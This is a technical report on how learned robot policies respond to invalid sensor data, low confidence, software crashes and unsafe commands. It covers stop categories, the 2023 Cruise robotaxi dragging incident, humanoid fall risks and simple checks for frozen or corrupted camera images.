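# How learned robot policies should handle invalid observations, low confidence, crashes and unsafe commands, and how to simulate it

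## How a learned robot policy runs and what can go wrong

A learned robot policy is a function, fitted to data, that takes sensor readings and returns robot motion. A conventional factory robot replays a path that an engineer programmed, whereas a learned policy computes its path from the current camera images, so it can pick up a mug that has moved a few centimetres since yesterday. Developers usually train such policies by imitation. A person, or a planning program with full knowledge of the scene, performs a task many times, and training adjusts the policy until its output matches the recorded motion.

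The policy runs in a loop with sensors, a controller, motors and the physical scene. Problems can start in any part of the loop, and the right response depends a good deal on where they started.

### The control loop

*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing robots in simulation, describes the loop with three equations. At time step t, the state sₜ covers the robot, the objects around it and the physical conditions. The sensors turn that state into an observation, oₜ = ψ(sₜ). The policy turns the observation into an action, aₜ = π(oₜ). Physics then produces the next state, sₜ₊₁ = δ(sₜ, aₜ), and the loop repeats.

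The policy receives only the observation oₜ, not the state sₜ. If the observation stops matching the world, the policy can compute a motion that is reasonable for a scene that no longer exists.

On a real machine, a low-level controller sits between the policy and the motors. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the controller computes motor commands from the chosen action and feedback, the actuators apply them to the body, and new observations provide evidence of what physically happened. For example, if the policy outputs "move the hand two centimetres left", the controller calculates how far each joint has to turn.

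Much recent research concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that take camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". The common recipe, described in *FoveaVLA* (2026), is to start from a vision-language model already trained on images and text, add a component that produces actions, and train the result to imitate robot demonstrations. The pretraining adds knowledge of objects and words that robot data alone would hardly cover. Designs differ in how they produce the motion. According to *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), RT-2 and OpenVLA divide the range of motion into discrete tokens and generate them in sequence, as a language model generates text, while π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) and GR00T (NVIDIA) generate continuous values. In either case, a typical action consists of seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three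 for rotating it and one for the gripper.

### What each sensor contributes

A typical setup has a scene camera, which views the whole workspace from outside, and a wrist camera, which is mounted on the arm and views the area near the fingers. Many policies also receive proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joint angles, hand position and gripper opening. Some run without it, including the released π0.5 model for LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks.

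*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han et al., 2026) measured how much policies depend on these inputs by erasing selected items from one camera's image in LIBERO without changing the physics. For policies without proprioception, erasing the objects from the scene view reduced the share of episodes completed from about 95% to 36.0% (π0.5) and 57.3% (GR00T). Erasing them from the wrist view reduced it to 2.7% and zero, even though the scene camera still showed every object.

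Proprioception partly compensated for what the cameras couldn't see. When the researchers hid the arm and the palm of the gripper from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of episodes without proprioception and in 63.3% with it. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, proprioception did not improve the success rate. That makes sense, since joint readings can locate the hand but not the objects.

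The inputs also arrive at different speeds. *πR²* (2026) splits them into a fast channel for proprioception, which is updated at every control tick, and a slow channel for vision and language features, which can be several ticks old when the policy uses them.

### Action chunks, and a mug in transit

Large models produce outputs more slowly than a controller needs commands. Most VLAs therefore output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions from a single computation. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) distinguishes the chunk size, the number of actions the policy predicts, from the execution horizon, the number the robot carries out before the next computation. A longer execution horizon makes motion smoother and requires fewer computations, but the robot reacts more slowly when the scene changes.

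Published settings vary widely. The humanoid policy *ω-0* (2026) predicts 25 actions and executes eight, and each prediction takes about 0.14 seconds to compute. In simulation, Suh and colleagues ran π0.5 at 20 actions per second. It predicted ten actions and executed five, so it received a new image every 0.25 seconds. On their real arm, a WidowX, the controller ran at 9 Hz and executed eight actions per prediction, so nearly 0.9 seconds passed between images.

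In a hypothetical example, a robot arm carries a mug across a table at 0.5 metres per second. The policy supplies actions in chunks of ten, and the controller executes all ten at a rate of 20 per second, so one chunk lasts 10 / 20 = 0.5 seconds. The mug therefore travels 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 metres before a new image can change its path. During that time, the joint sensors and the controller only keep the arm on its existing path. If a hand enters the path just after the camera takes its picture, the actions in that chunk don't account for it.

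Computation time either makes this problem worse or only slows the robot down, depending on the design. In synchronous operation, the arm pauses while the policy computes. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) contrasts this with asynchronous operation, in which the policy prepares the next chunk while the arm executes the current one. The arm no longer pauses, but each new chunk is based on an old picture, which *FutureRTC* (2026) describes as a misalignment between prediction and execution. If the mug-carrying policy took 0.14 seconds to compute, as *ω-0* does, the mug would move another 7 centimetres between the picture and the first action based on it.

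### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on dependable computers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

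In the mug example, the fault is a loose camera cable. The camera software keeps supplying the last good picture, so the error is an outdated image of the scene in the robot's memory. The failure occurs when the arm drives the mug into a shelf. Many errors never cause a failure. If the cable comes loose while the arm is parked and someone reconnects it before the arm moves, the outdated image does no harm. A fault can also lie dormant for months. For example, a bug in the code that handles late answers has no effect until an answer is late.

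The chain repeats from one component to the next. *A Survey on Resilience in the IoT* (2021) points out that a failure of component A can appear as an external fault to component B if B relies on correct results from A. For example, when a camera delivers a stale image, the camera has failed, and the stale image is an external fault to the policy. Anyone who reports a failure therefore has to name the system that failed.

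Papers use these words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765:2017, which defines a fault as the manifestation of an error, roughly the reverse of the 2004 order. The three words keep their 2004 meanings below.

The 2004 taxonomy is harder to apply to learned policies when the fault lies in the training data. Suppose every mug in the demonstrations was ceramic, and the arm misses the handle of a clear glass mug even though every cable is sound and every program runs as written. The taxonomy includes faults introduced during development, and a gap in the training data can count as one, but nobody can trace it to a particular line of code.

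Telling the three apart requires records, and a simulator can record much more than a real robot because it holds the full state sₜ. In the setup *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* (2026) describes, that state includes each object's true position and velocity at every tick. Suh and colleagues logged contacts, forces, joint speeds and object positions after every simulated step, so they could define a drop as an object leaving the fingers after an established grasp and falling more than 5 centimetres within a tenth of a second. In the WidowX trials, an operator instead noted, once per trial, whether the arm had touched something it shouldn't or dropped the block. A simulator can also repeat a run from the same starting state with the same random seeds, so it is well suited to fault injection, the deliberate introduction of a defined fault.

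Simulator records also have gaps. Sampling 20 times a second misses force peaks between samples, and the force log in that study did not record which two bodies had collided. In simulation, frozen images made the arm move towards its joint limits much more often, but the hardware trials did not consistently show that pattern.

### Where the four triggers sit

Four kinds of event call for a response other than carrying on with the task. Each has its own place on the loop.

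| Trigger | Place on the loop | In the mug example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid observation | The input, between sensors and policy | The wrist camera keeps repeating an image from before the lift |
| Low confidence | Inside the policy | The mug is clear glass, and the policy's predicted paths scatter widely |
| Crash or late answer | The software that runs the policy | The policy program stops in mid-carry, and the controller reaches the end of its ten actions |
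| Constraint-violating command | The policy's output, or the instruction it receives | A chunk would swing the mug past someone's face at 1.5 m/s, or a user asks the robot to pour hot tea on a keyboard |

"Crash" here always means a software crash, in which a program terminates or hangs. A collision between the arm and an object is a failure as defined above, and any of the four triggers can lead to one.

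The last row covers two different problems. A motion command can break a physical limit on speed, force or distance, and software can check for this numerically. The robot should also refuse some instructions that are physically easy to carry out, and those numerical checks won't catch them.

Low confidence differs from the other triggers because usually no component reports it. A missing image leaves a gap in a data stream and a crashed program stops responding, but a policy with low confidence still returns its seven numbers per action in the usual format. Somebody has to compute a separate confidence score from the policy's inputs, internal values or outputs, and then show that the score falls before failures.

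The triggers can also be hard to tell apart. When the policy's output arrives late, the arm keeps following a chunk based on an old image, which from the outside looks much like a frozen camera. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the execution late, and only evidence from the components involved can show which. A robot that must respond within a fraction of a second will often have to act before the cause is known.

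### Why an ordinary policy keeps moving

The policy π maps every observation to an action, and none of the action's seven numbers can signal that the image is unusable or that no one gave an instruction. An all-black image is still a grid of pixel values of the right size, and an empty instruction is still a string of text, so the policy computes a chunk of actions from them as usual. An action of all zeros would keep the arm still for one step, but training does little to make the policy produce one.

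Developers deliberately remove actions with almost no motion from the training data. *OpenVLA* (2024) did this because the policy otherwise learned to copy them and froze indefinitely at certain points of a task. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes filtering for the same reason. The filter discarded about a third of the actions that a motion planner had generated, and the policy got stuck much less often. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) filters out such actions too, along with unsuccessful episodes, so the policy learns from runs in which the robot moves nearly all the time and always finishes the task.

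The data lack examples that pair a bad input with a deliberate stop. Putting the idle moments back would not solve the problem by itself. They are pauses in the middle of good runs, so policies that copied them froze at the wrong times.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six trained policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen that offered ten possible tasks, with 200 starting states for each policy. A policy passed an episode only if the arm stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting position, touched nothing and completed no task. No policy passed a single episode. Five of the six completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed almost nothing, but the stove was the first thing its gripper touched in 198 of 200 episodes. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" produced no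 stops, and three of the policies completed more unrequested tasks. These results come from one simulated kitchen layout, so the exact rates won't transfer to other robots, but the layout is less likely to explain why none of the six policies ever stopped.

Stopping partway through a task is harder still. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies modified with other researchers' methods to suppress one particular task. In simulation, they let the original policy begin that task and then handed control to the modified one. Some modified policies never turned on a stove when they ran from the start, but turned it on in every episode when they took over midway. Others didn't finish their task but dropped the bottle the arm was holding.

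The right command for "hold still" depends on whether the robot is holding something. Jang and colleagues blocked unwanted starts with a command that sets the arm's motion to zero and opens the gripper. This is harmless at the start of an episode, when the gripper is empty, but it would drop the mug if the robot were carrying it across the table. Liu and colleagues trained their policy on a target that also sets arm motion to zero but copies the gripper command from the demonstration at that point in the task, so a closed gripper stays closed.

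## What counts as acceptable failure handling

A frozen camera, a crashed program and an unsafe command all require a fallback, the behaviour that takes over when the policy is not allowed to continue. The fallback has to specify more than "stop the robot", the usual first answer, because an arm can stop with its motors on or off, with its gripper open or closed, and above an empty table or on top of someone's hand. Some robots fall over when switched off.

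### Seven possible responses

The responses differ in how much the robot still does, and in what has to keep working for it to do that.

| Response | What the robot does | What must still work | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced ability | Carries on under tighter limits, for example without a failed camera | Enough sensors and software for the task | The remaining sensors don't cover what the lost one did |
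| Slow down | Follows the same plan at lower speed | The policy and its inputs | If the image is frozen, the same collision happens later and more gently |
| Hold | Keeps its position and grip with the motors on | Power, joint sensors and the low-level controller | The arm keeps pressing on a trapped hand |
| Retreat | Moves to a known position, for example back the way it came | The same, plus a clear path | Something has moved into the path |
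| Controlled stop | Brakes under control, then switches the motors off | Power and the controller until standstill | The load or the robot's own body needs power afterwards |
| Power cut | Loses motor power at once | Mechanical brakes, if it has any | The arm leaves its path, or a two-legged robot falls |
| Handover to a person | Asks someone to decide or take control | A communication link and an available person | The robot needs another response while it waits |

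The available responses depend on the policy as well as the machine. The policies that Suh and colleagues tested relied heavily on the wrist camera, so continuing with the scene camera alone isn't viable for them.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, ranked malfunctions by how much driving ability they left and set a response for each level, as shown in an investigation report it filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). In the first degraded state, the car finishes its shift and then goes for service. In the second, it completes the trip under stricter driving limits, and in the third, it pulls over at the roadside. In the fourth, the main driving system has partly failed, so a secondary system slows the car while steering it away from places such as intersections. In the fifth, the main system has failed completely,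 and the car brakes quickly in its own lane. The manoeuvres sensibly get simpler as ability falls, because pulling over takes perception and steering that a badly damaged system may no longer have.

### Stopping with and without power

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains what they mean for the company's robot arms.

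A category 0 stop removes power immediately. Each joint then brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. Universal Robots uses this stop when the robot exceeds a safety limit or when a fault occurs in the safety-related parts of the control system. After such a fault, the control system is not a reliable way to bring the arm to a controlled stop.

A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the arm brakes along its path, and cuts it once the arm is still. A category 2 stop brakes the same way but leaves the power on afterwards. The motor stays under speed or position control, according to Eaton, an electrical equipment maker. In the table above, category 0 is the power cut, category 1 is the controlled stop and category 2 is the hold.

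None of the three stop categories is best for every machine. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* bases the choice on the machine's risk assessment and functional requirements. Eaton warns that category 2 must not be used for switching off in dangerous situations, presumably because a powered motor can start again if its controller malfunctions. Cutting the power is also hazardous because an axis can coast before it stops, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to stay out of the machine's working area while it does.

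The categories cover what happens to the motors, but not whether the gripper should stay closed or whether the robot has stopped in a good place.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and the minimal risk condition

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by abandoning its task and entering a safe state, a condition in which the particular robot can remain in its current scene without unacceptable risk. A fail-operational system can still function well enough to continue after a fault, usually because it has a backup.

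An arm bolted to a bench can often be fail-safe, because its joint brakes hold it wherever it stops. A car on a motorway or a two-legged robot in mid-stride needs working control to reach a safe state, so it has to be fail-operational for a few seconds before it can be fail-safe. Cruise's design allowed the car, after a malfunction, to switch to a backup system or manoeuvre into a "minimal risk condition".

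The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE J3016, which defines terms for automated driving. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) quotes the definition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk doesn't have to be objectively minimal, and that J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope. A car can therefore meet this definition and still be in a dangerous place.

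### Six criteria

"Acceptable" has to be specific enough that someone can check it on a recorded run. Six criteria do most of that work:

1. The response is prompt. The clock runs from the start of the fault to the first changed motor command.
2. Motion after detection is bounded. Distance, speed and contact force stay below limits that the developer set beforehand.
3. The robot ends in a state that is safe for this robot and this scene.
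4. It stays there until someone with the authority to do so resets it.
5. It reports the cause, and the report matches what actually went wrong.
6. The response is rare on healthy runs. A fallback on a run that would have gone well is a false stop.

The list combines several sources, and some criteria have firmer support than others. The third follows from Koopman's objection to the minimal risk condition. The fourth is the closest to an existing rule. According to Control Design, the American machine standard NFPA 79 requires a reset to the initial state after a category 0 stop. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), a trade-magazine article, supports the first and fifth by asking engineers to document how quickly a withdrawn permission reaches the actuators and who approved the resulting behaviour. Applying these rules to learned policies is this report's extension, and the second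 and sixth criteria are its additions.

A short calculation shows what the second criterion demands. If the arm moves at speed v, begins to brake t seconds after the alarm and then slows at a constant rate a, it travels

D = v·t + v² / (2a)

before it stands still. Take the arm that carries a mug at 0.5 metres per second, and suppose it can brake at 2 metres per second squared. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the mug travels 5 centimetres before braking and about 6 more during it. If the controller first finishes a half-second action chunk, the total rises to about 31 centimetres. Halving the speed with the 0.1-second delay cuts the distance from 11 centimetres to 4. Slowing down is therefore useful even when the robot has no idea what is wrong, since it makes any later stop shorter.

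The sixth criterion is harder to meet than it looks because a runtime monitor, the software that watches a running policy and raises alarms, can raise a false alarm at every check. A monitor that checks 20 times a second makes 1,200 checks in a one-minute task. If each check has a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, about 11% of healthy runs (1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰) will end in a false stop. Real checks are not independent, because an odd image tends to be followed by a similar one, so the true figure could be quite different. The developer should measure false stops per run or per hour, not per check.

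Making a monitor more sensitive usually helps the first criterion and hurts the sixth. The fourth can also conflict with the sixth. If a robot needs a human reset every time someone walks past, its owner will soon look for a way to disable the safety function. Mint reported that Nvidia's Amit Goel described a less strict arrangement for humanoids, in which the safety system stops the robot when conditions aren't safe and lets it work when they are. That seems reasonable when a sensor directly measures the hazard and can confirm that it has gone, as when a person crosses the robot's path and leaves, but much less so when the cause is unknown. A loose camera cable can reconnect for a second, and a robot that restarts whenever the picture returns could start moving just as someone reaches in to fix the cable.

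### The Cruise accident

The best-documented case against "just stop" involves a car that did stop, for about a twentieth of a second.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with no passengers. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It then moved off with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

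Cruise's filing includes an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it hired, that traces the second movement to a wrong diagnosis. The collision software located an impact using the tracked positions of nearby objects from just before it. At that moment the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it.

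A side impact triggered an attempt to stop in the outermost lane, a milder response than the emergency stop a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane edge, so the software rejected the spot and drove on.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies, where a system works as built but its design can't cope with the situation. Cruise's software treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user for the collision response, so the missing classification didn't cause the movement either. The car's design allowed it to move by itself after a collision that its software had put in the same class as hitting a person.

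The car's handling of the accident fails most of the six criteria, most clearly the fourth. Remote assistance staff connected to the car within about five seconds, while it was still moving, and one of them later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet. If the car had stayed still for those few seconds, someone who had seen her could have decided whether it should move. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after a detected collision, even under public pressure to clear the road, and that no vehicle should move until the position of everyone nearby is unambiguous, including anyone who may be under it.

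Koopman reports that the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres), a limit that did not protect her. The car stopped sooner because her body was holding back a wheel, and the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds put it into a degraded state. The car still had no record of a person underneath, although her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout.

Wrong reports continued after the car had stopped for good. Remote assistance described the event as a minor collision, and about 20 minutes after the impact Cruise's incident team gave it the matching severity label. The company raised the label to major accident with injury only after about two hours.

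The accounts differ on whether a faster reaction would have prevented the collision. The pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and the car sent its first braking and steering commands roughly half a second later, 0.25 seconds before impact. Koopman, citing Exponent's analysis, writes that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact. Exponent states in its summary that the collision may not have been avoidable, even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. The dispute matters less for the dragging, which began after the car had stopped.

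Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its car to move so soon after a crash because the company had been criticized for earlier incidents in which stranded cars blocked traffic, though he doesn't document this. If he is right, an effort to keep cars from blocking traffic weakened the response in a case where stopping was essential. Setting a single limit on false stops for all triggers makes that mistake more likely. A car should move on quickly after halting for a plastic bag, but it can wait a long time after registering a collision with an unknown object.

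These accounts all rest on evidence from Cruise. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm behind the main report had both Cruise and General Motors as clients, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman worked from the same documents and advises readers to assume that they present Cruise as favourably as possible, which makes the damaging parts more credible. Exponent itself concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

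### Robots that fall and grippers that open

Unlike a robotaxi, a two-legged humanoid usually can't stand still without power. Some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (90 kilograms), according to Mint, and Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Makers told the same reporter that they knew of nobody who had been seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, so the concern is based more on mechanics than on accident records.

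The mechanics leave little time. As a rough model, treat the robot as a rigid stick with all its mass at height l above the ankle. Without motor torque, a small lean θ grows according to

θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t / τ), where τ = √(l / g)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For l = 0.9 metres, τ is about 0.3 seconds. A robot that leans by 2 degrees when the power goes will lean by about 27 degrees one second later. Real knees buckle and real feet slip, so this gives only the scale, but it is far too fast for a person to step in. Anything that makes the fall safer has to be in the design already.

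Agility Robotics uses a category 1 stop on its humanoid robot Digit. When someone presses the emergency button, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This stop can't keep Digit upright if the battery connection fails or the balance controller crashes, because it depends on both.

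Neura Robotics, a German company, claims to have a solution for some of those cases. Its founder, David Reger, told the reporter that if the company's 176-pound (80-kilogram) humanoid detects a problem such as an unresponsive knee, it first tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. A vertical collapse would cover less floor than a topple, which is an advantage if it works. Reger gave no figures for how far the parts spread, how often the manoeuvre succeeds, or what happens when the robot is carrying something.

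Agility's newer Digit 5 lowers itself before anything has failed. The company says the robot continuously monitors for people and avoids them, stops or sits down in response. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If the robot can stay in that position without power, it becomes acceptable to switch it off near people, which it isn't while the robot is standing. A promotional video can't show how often the robot misses a person or kneels for no reason.

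Other companies avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base so that most of the weight sits low, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot "will not fall". Such a robot can't handle stairs or rough ground, but it is much more likely to stay where it is after a power cut.

Arms on a stable base have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the gripper may need power to hold its load. A stop command that opens the gripper, like the one Jang and colleagues used, would release the load. A power failure can do the same without any command. A suction gripper can drop a box when its pump stops, while a gripper with a closing spring keeps hold of it. But if the spring has closed the gripper on someone's finger, the gripper should open. The fallback therefore has to depend on what the gripper is holding.

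### The standard for robots that need power to stand

The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, distinguishes robots that stay up without power from robots that don't. Its key term, "actively controlled stability", refers to a robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers two-legged and four-legged robots, as well as machines that balance on wheels.

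Existing standards leave a gap there, according to the proposal for the new standard, which the British standards body BSI has published. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes such robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* credits Agility with proposing a standard of this kind.

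ISO lists the document as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage at which the content can still change. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that ISO had approved the project in May 2025 and that the working group aimed to publish it around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

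Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover homes. A planned second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications. For now, humanoids in factories mostly work behind barriers. Agility's chief executive said in ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* that no humanoid was certified to operate outside a protected area. A barrier is a crude but effective way to meet the third criterion, because a robot that falls inside an empty enclosure mainly damages itself.

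### When permission ends halfway through an action

A robot may have to stop even when nothing is wrong with it. An operator may end a job, a time limit may expire, or a supervising system may revoke the robot's right to act. Gill-Lakhowal argues that such a withdrawal differs from a fault or a hazard, and that an action can be safe but unauthorised. However, physical actions can't simply be undone partway through, and stopping midway can create a new risk.

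The article's remedy is an approved exit state, which engineers choose beforehand as the state the machine should end up in if it loses permission during an action. Some factories already have part of this through PackML, a common model of machine states in packaging; ISA-88, a standard for batch processes; or fail positions, such as a valve that springs shut without power. The article advises engineers to check how much of the process these actually cover.

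For the arm with the mug, an exit plan could have three entries. Before the grasp, the arm holds still. During the carry, it lowers the mug to the nearest clear part of the table and then stops. While pouring tea, it first turns the mug upright. Each entry also needs to specify a time limit and which software carries it out. If the operator withdrew permission because the policy was behaving strangely, that policy shouldn't control how the mug is put down.

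Gill-Lakhowal proposes a direct test that withdraws permission at random points and compares the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Random timing matters because the difficult moments are short. A gripper may take a quarter of a second to close on a mug, and a test that always interrupts the arm in mid-carry would miss the moment when the mug is half held.

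## Missing, frozen and corrupted sensor data

An observation is invalid if the sensor input does not describe the present scene because it is missing, late, frozen, corrupted or physically impossible. A policy computes an action from any image of the right size, so invalid observations can go undetected for a whole run. The robot can start a fallback only after some component detects that it needs one.

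Engineers can classify these faults by cause or by symptom. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts faults in the sensors that self-driving cars use to perceive their surroundings by root cause, so it puts heat that deforms a sensor's hardware in a different category from heat that slowly shifts its calibration. This classification helps whoever repairs the sensor, but a running robot has only the data, so its checks have to start from symptoms.

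| What gives the fault away | Cheapest check | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or non-numeric values | Test for presence, array size and finite numbers | The driver software fills the gap with zeros |
| Values out of range | Compare each value and its rate of change with fixed limits | A joint sensor is stuck at a possible angle |
| Old timestamp | Subtract the timestamp from the current time | An old picture carries a new timestamp |
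| Repeated frame | Compare the picture with the previous one, pixel by pixel | A recording of earlier pictures plays in a loop |
| Plausible but wrong values | Compare with a second sensor or with the robot's own motion | Both sources are wrong in the same way |

All of these except the comparison between sources take a few lines of code and almost no computing time, so there is little reason to leave any of them out.

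### Missing and impossible values

*Fault Matters* (2019), a paper on networks of small connected sensors, defines a data-loss fault as a reading with a null value. Software can test for null directly, but it also has to test for NaN ("not a number"), the value that arithmetic returns for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so the rule "stop if the angle exceeds the limit" won't stop a robot whose angle reading is NaN, but the rule "continue only if the angle is within the limits" will.

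Missing data often look like real data by the time they reach the policy. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025) models the speed sensor on a robot's wheel as

ω = (1 − ε)·ω_actual + ε·ω_sat

where ε is the severity of the fault. At ε = 1 the actual speed drops out of the equation. If ω_sat is also zero, the sensor has lost its signal and reports zero, which is the correct reading for a parked robot. If ω_sat has some other value, the reading is stuck there. These are close parallels to the two camera faults that researchers have studied most in learned policies: blackout, in which the image turns black, and freezing, in which the last image before the fault repeats.

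Checking whether every pixel is exactly zero catches a simulated blackout, but a real camera under a cloth still produces some noise, so the test has to use average brightness. In experiments on a real arm, *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) reports dim scene-camera images with an average brightness of 15 to 19 on a scale from 0 to 255, against about 128 in normal lighting. A threshold of 20 would reject all of these dim images. It is better to record images with the lens covered and in the worst light the policy can handle, then set the threshold between their brightness levels.

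Range limits catch a joint reading of 700 degrees, and a limit on the rate of change catches a reading that jumps by 40 degrees in a twentieth of a second. Neither catches a wrong value that stays within both limits. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, notes that a stuck value can lie inside the expected range, and describes drift as an error that grows slowly. *Fault Matters* adds the offset fault, in which the sensor adds a constant to every reading. If a shoulder joint reads 3 degrees too high and the hand is 0.6 metres from that joint, the computed hand position is off by about 3 centimetres, which is enough to miss a mug handle even though every reading stays within its limits.

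### Old and repeated pictures

Camera libraries already contain most of what a timestamp check needs. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes three ways to read a camera in its open-source library for robot learning. The plain read function waits for the camera and can block for a long time. A second function waits only up to a set limit, 200 milliseconds in the example code, and a third returns the newest picture at once. The last two raise an error when they have no recent enough picture to return. The control program has to catch that error and start a fallback, because otherwise the camera fault may crash the program.

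Control loops should normally take the newest picture and skip any they missed. OpenVINO's *Cameras*, part of the documentation for Intel's AI toolkit, explains that freshness matters more than completeness. The speed of the arm and the error the task can tolerate determine the maximum age of a picture. If the mug moves at 0.5 metres per second and its path can be off by 5 centimetres, the picture can be at most 0.1 seconds old.

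The timestamp may not record when the camera took the picture. In *Understanding Latency*, a thread on the forum of camera maker Stereolabs, a user quotes the definition of the timestamp for the company's ZED cameras as the time when the software extracted the frame from the USB stream. The user understands the gap between exposure and timestamp to vary by up to about four frames. At 30 frames per second, four frames last 0.13 seconds, in which the mug travels nearly 7 centimetres. If the camera and the policy run on different computers, any difference between their clocks adds to the error.

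A frozen picture with a new timestamp is harder to detect than one with an old timestamp. This easily happens when one program keeps the last good picture in memory and another gives it a new timestamp each time it sends it. The timestamp check then passes for as long as the fault lasts, and only comparing the pictures reveals it. On a real camera, sensor noise makes two live pictures of a motionless scene differ in at least a few pixels, so an exact match almost always means a copy.

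A repeated picture may be harmless. If the camera delivers 15 pictures per second and the control loop reads 20 times per second, a quarter of the reads return a picture the loop has already used. The check for a frozen camera should therefore measure how long the picture has stayed the same. Simulators can also cause false alarms, because a renderer without noise produces identical pictures whenever nothing moves.

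Suh and colleagues replaced a faulty camera's data inside the policy when all the pixels were zero or the picture exactly repeated the previous one. The first frozen picture can pass the repeat test because there is no earlier copy to match it with. A looped recording can pass for much longer because each picture differs from the one before it.

### Fresh pictures of the wrong scene

A camera image can be new, correctly timestamped and sharp but not show what is in front of the robot. *WasserMan* (Belov, Erkhov and colleagues, 2026) tested this fault separately from freezing in a simulator for underwater robots. The simulator ran 30 copies of a task in parallel and swapped wrist-camera images between pairs of copies, so each robot received a live view from another robot doing the same task. A separate test repeated each robot's first image for the whole episode. In both tests, the robots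 still received their own joint readings.

When the first picture was repeated, neither of two policy types succeeded in any of 90 episodes, on either a valve or a hatch. Swapping the pictures also reduced success to zero on the valve, but it had almost no effect on the hatch, where one policy type completed 90 of 90 episodes and the other 88.9%. The hatch policies evidently needed a picture that changed as the task progressed, but not necessarily one of their own hatch. A developer who saw only the hatch results might not notice that two cameras were plugged into the wrong ports.

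Two cameras can also disagree. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six policies in simulation with one camera's image edited and the other's left unchanged. When the cameras disagreed about how many objects there were, π0.5 succeeded in 79.2% of episodes, compared with 97.2% on normal images. When they disagreed about where an object was, its success rate fell to 52.5%. Unlike a wrong count, a wrong position gives the policy two places to reach for.

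Blur is a milder fault, but it can still prevent a grasp. In the *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation* experiments, π0.5 controlled a real arm while software blurred both live camera streams. At one blur setting, the gripper reached the object but did not grasp it. At a stronger setting, the arm still moved, but the gripper never opened by more than a millimetre, so the policy never attempted a grasp. A neural network that restored the images let the policy complete both tasks at the milder setting and took only about 2.5 milliseconds per step. Simple checks on image age and pixel range would not have stopped the blurred run, because every image was new and every pixel was in range.

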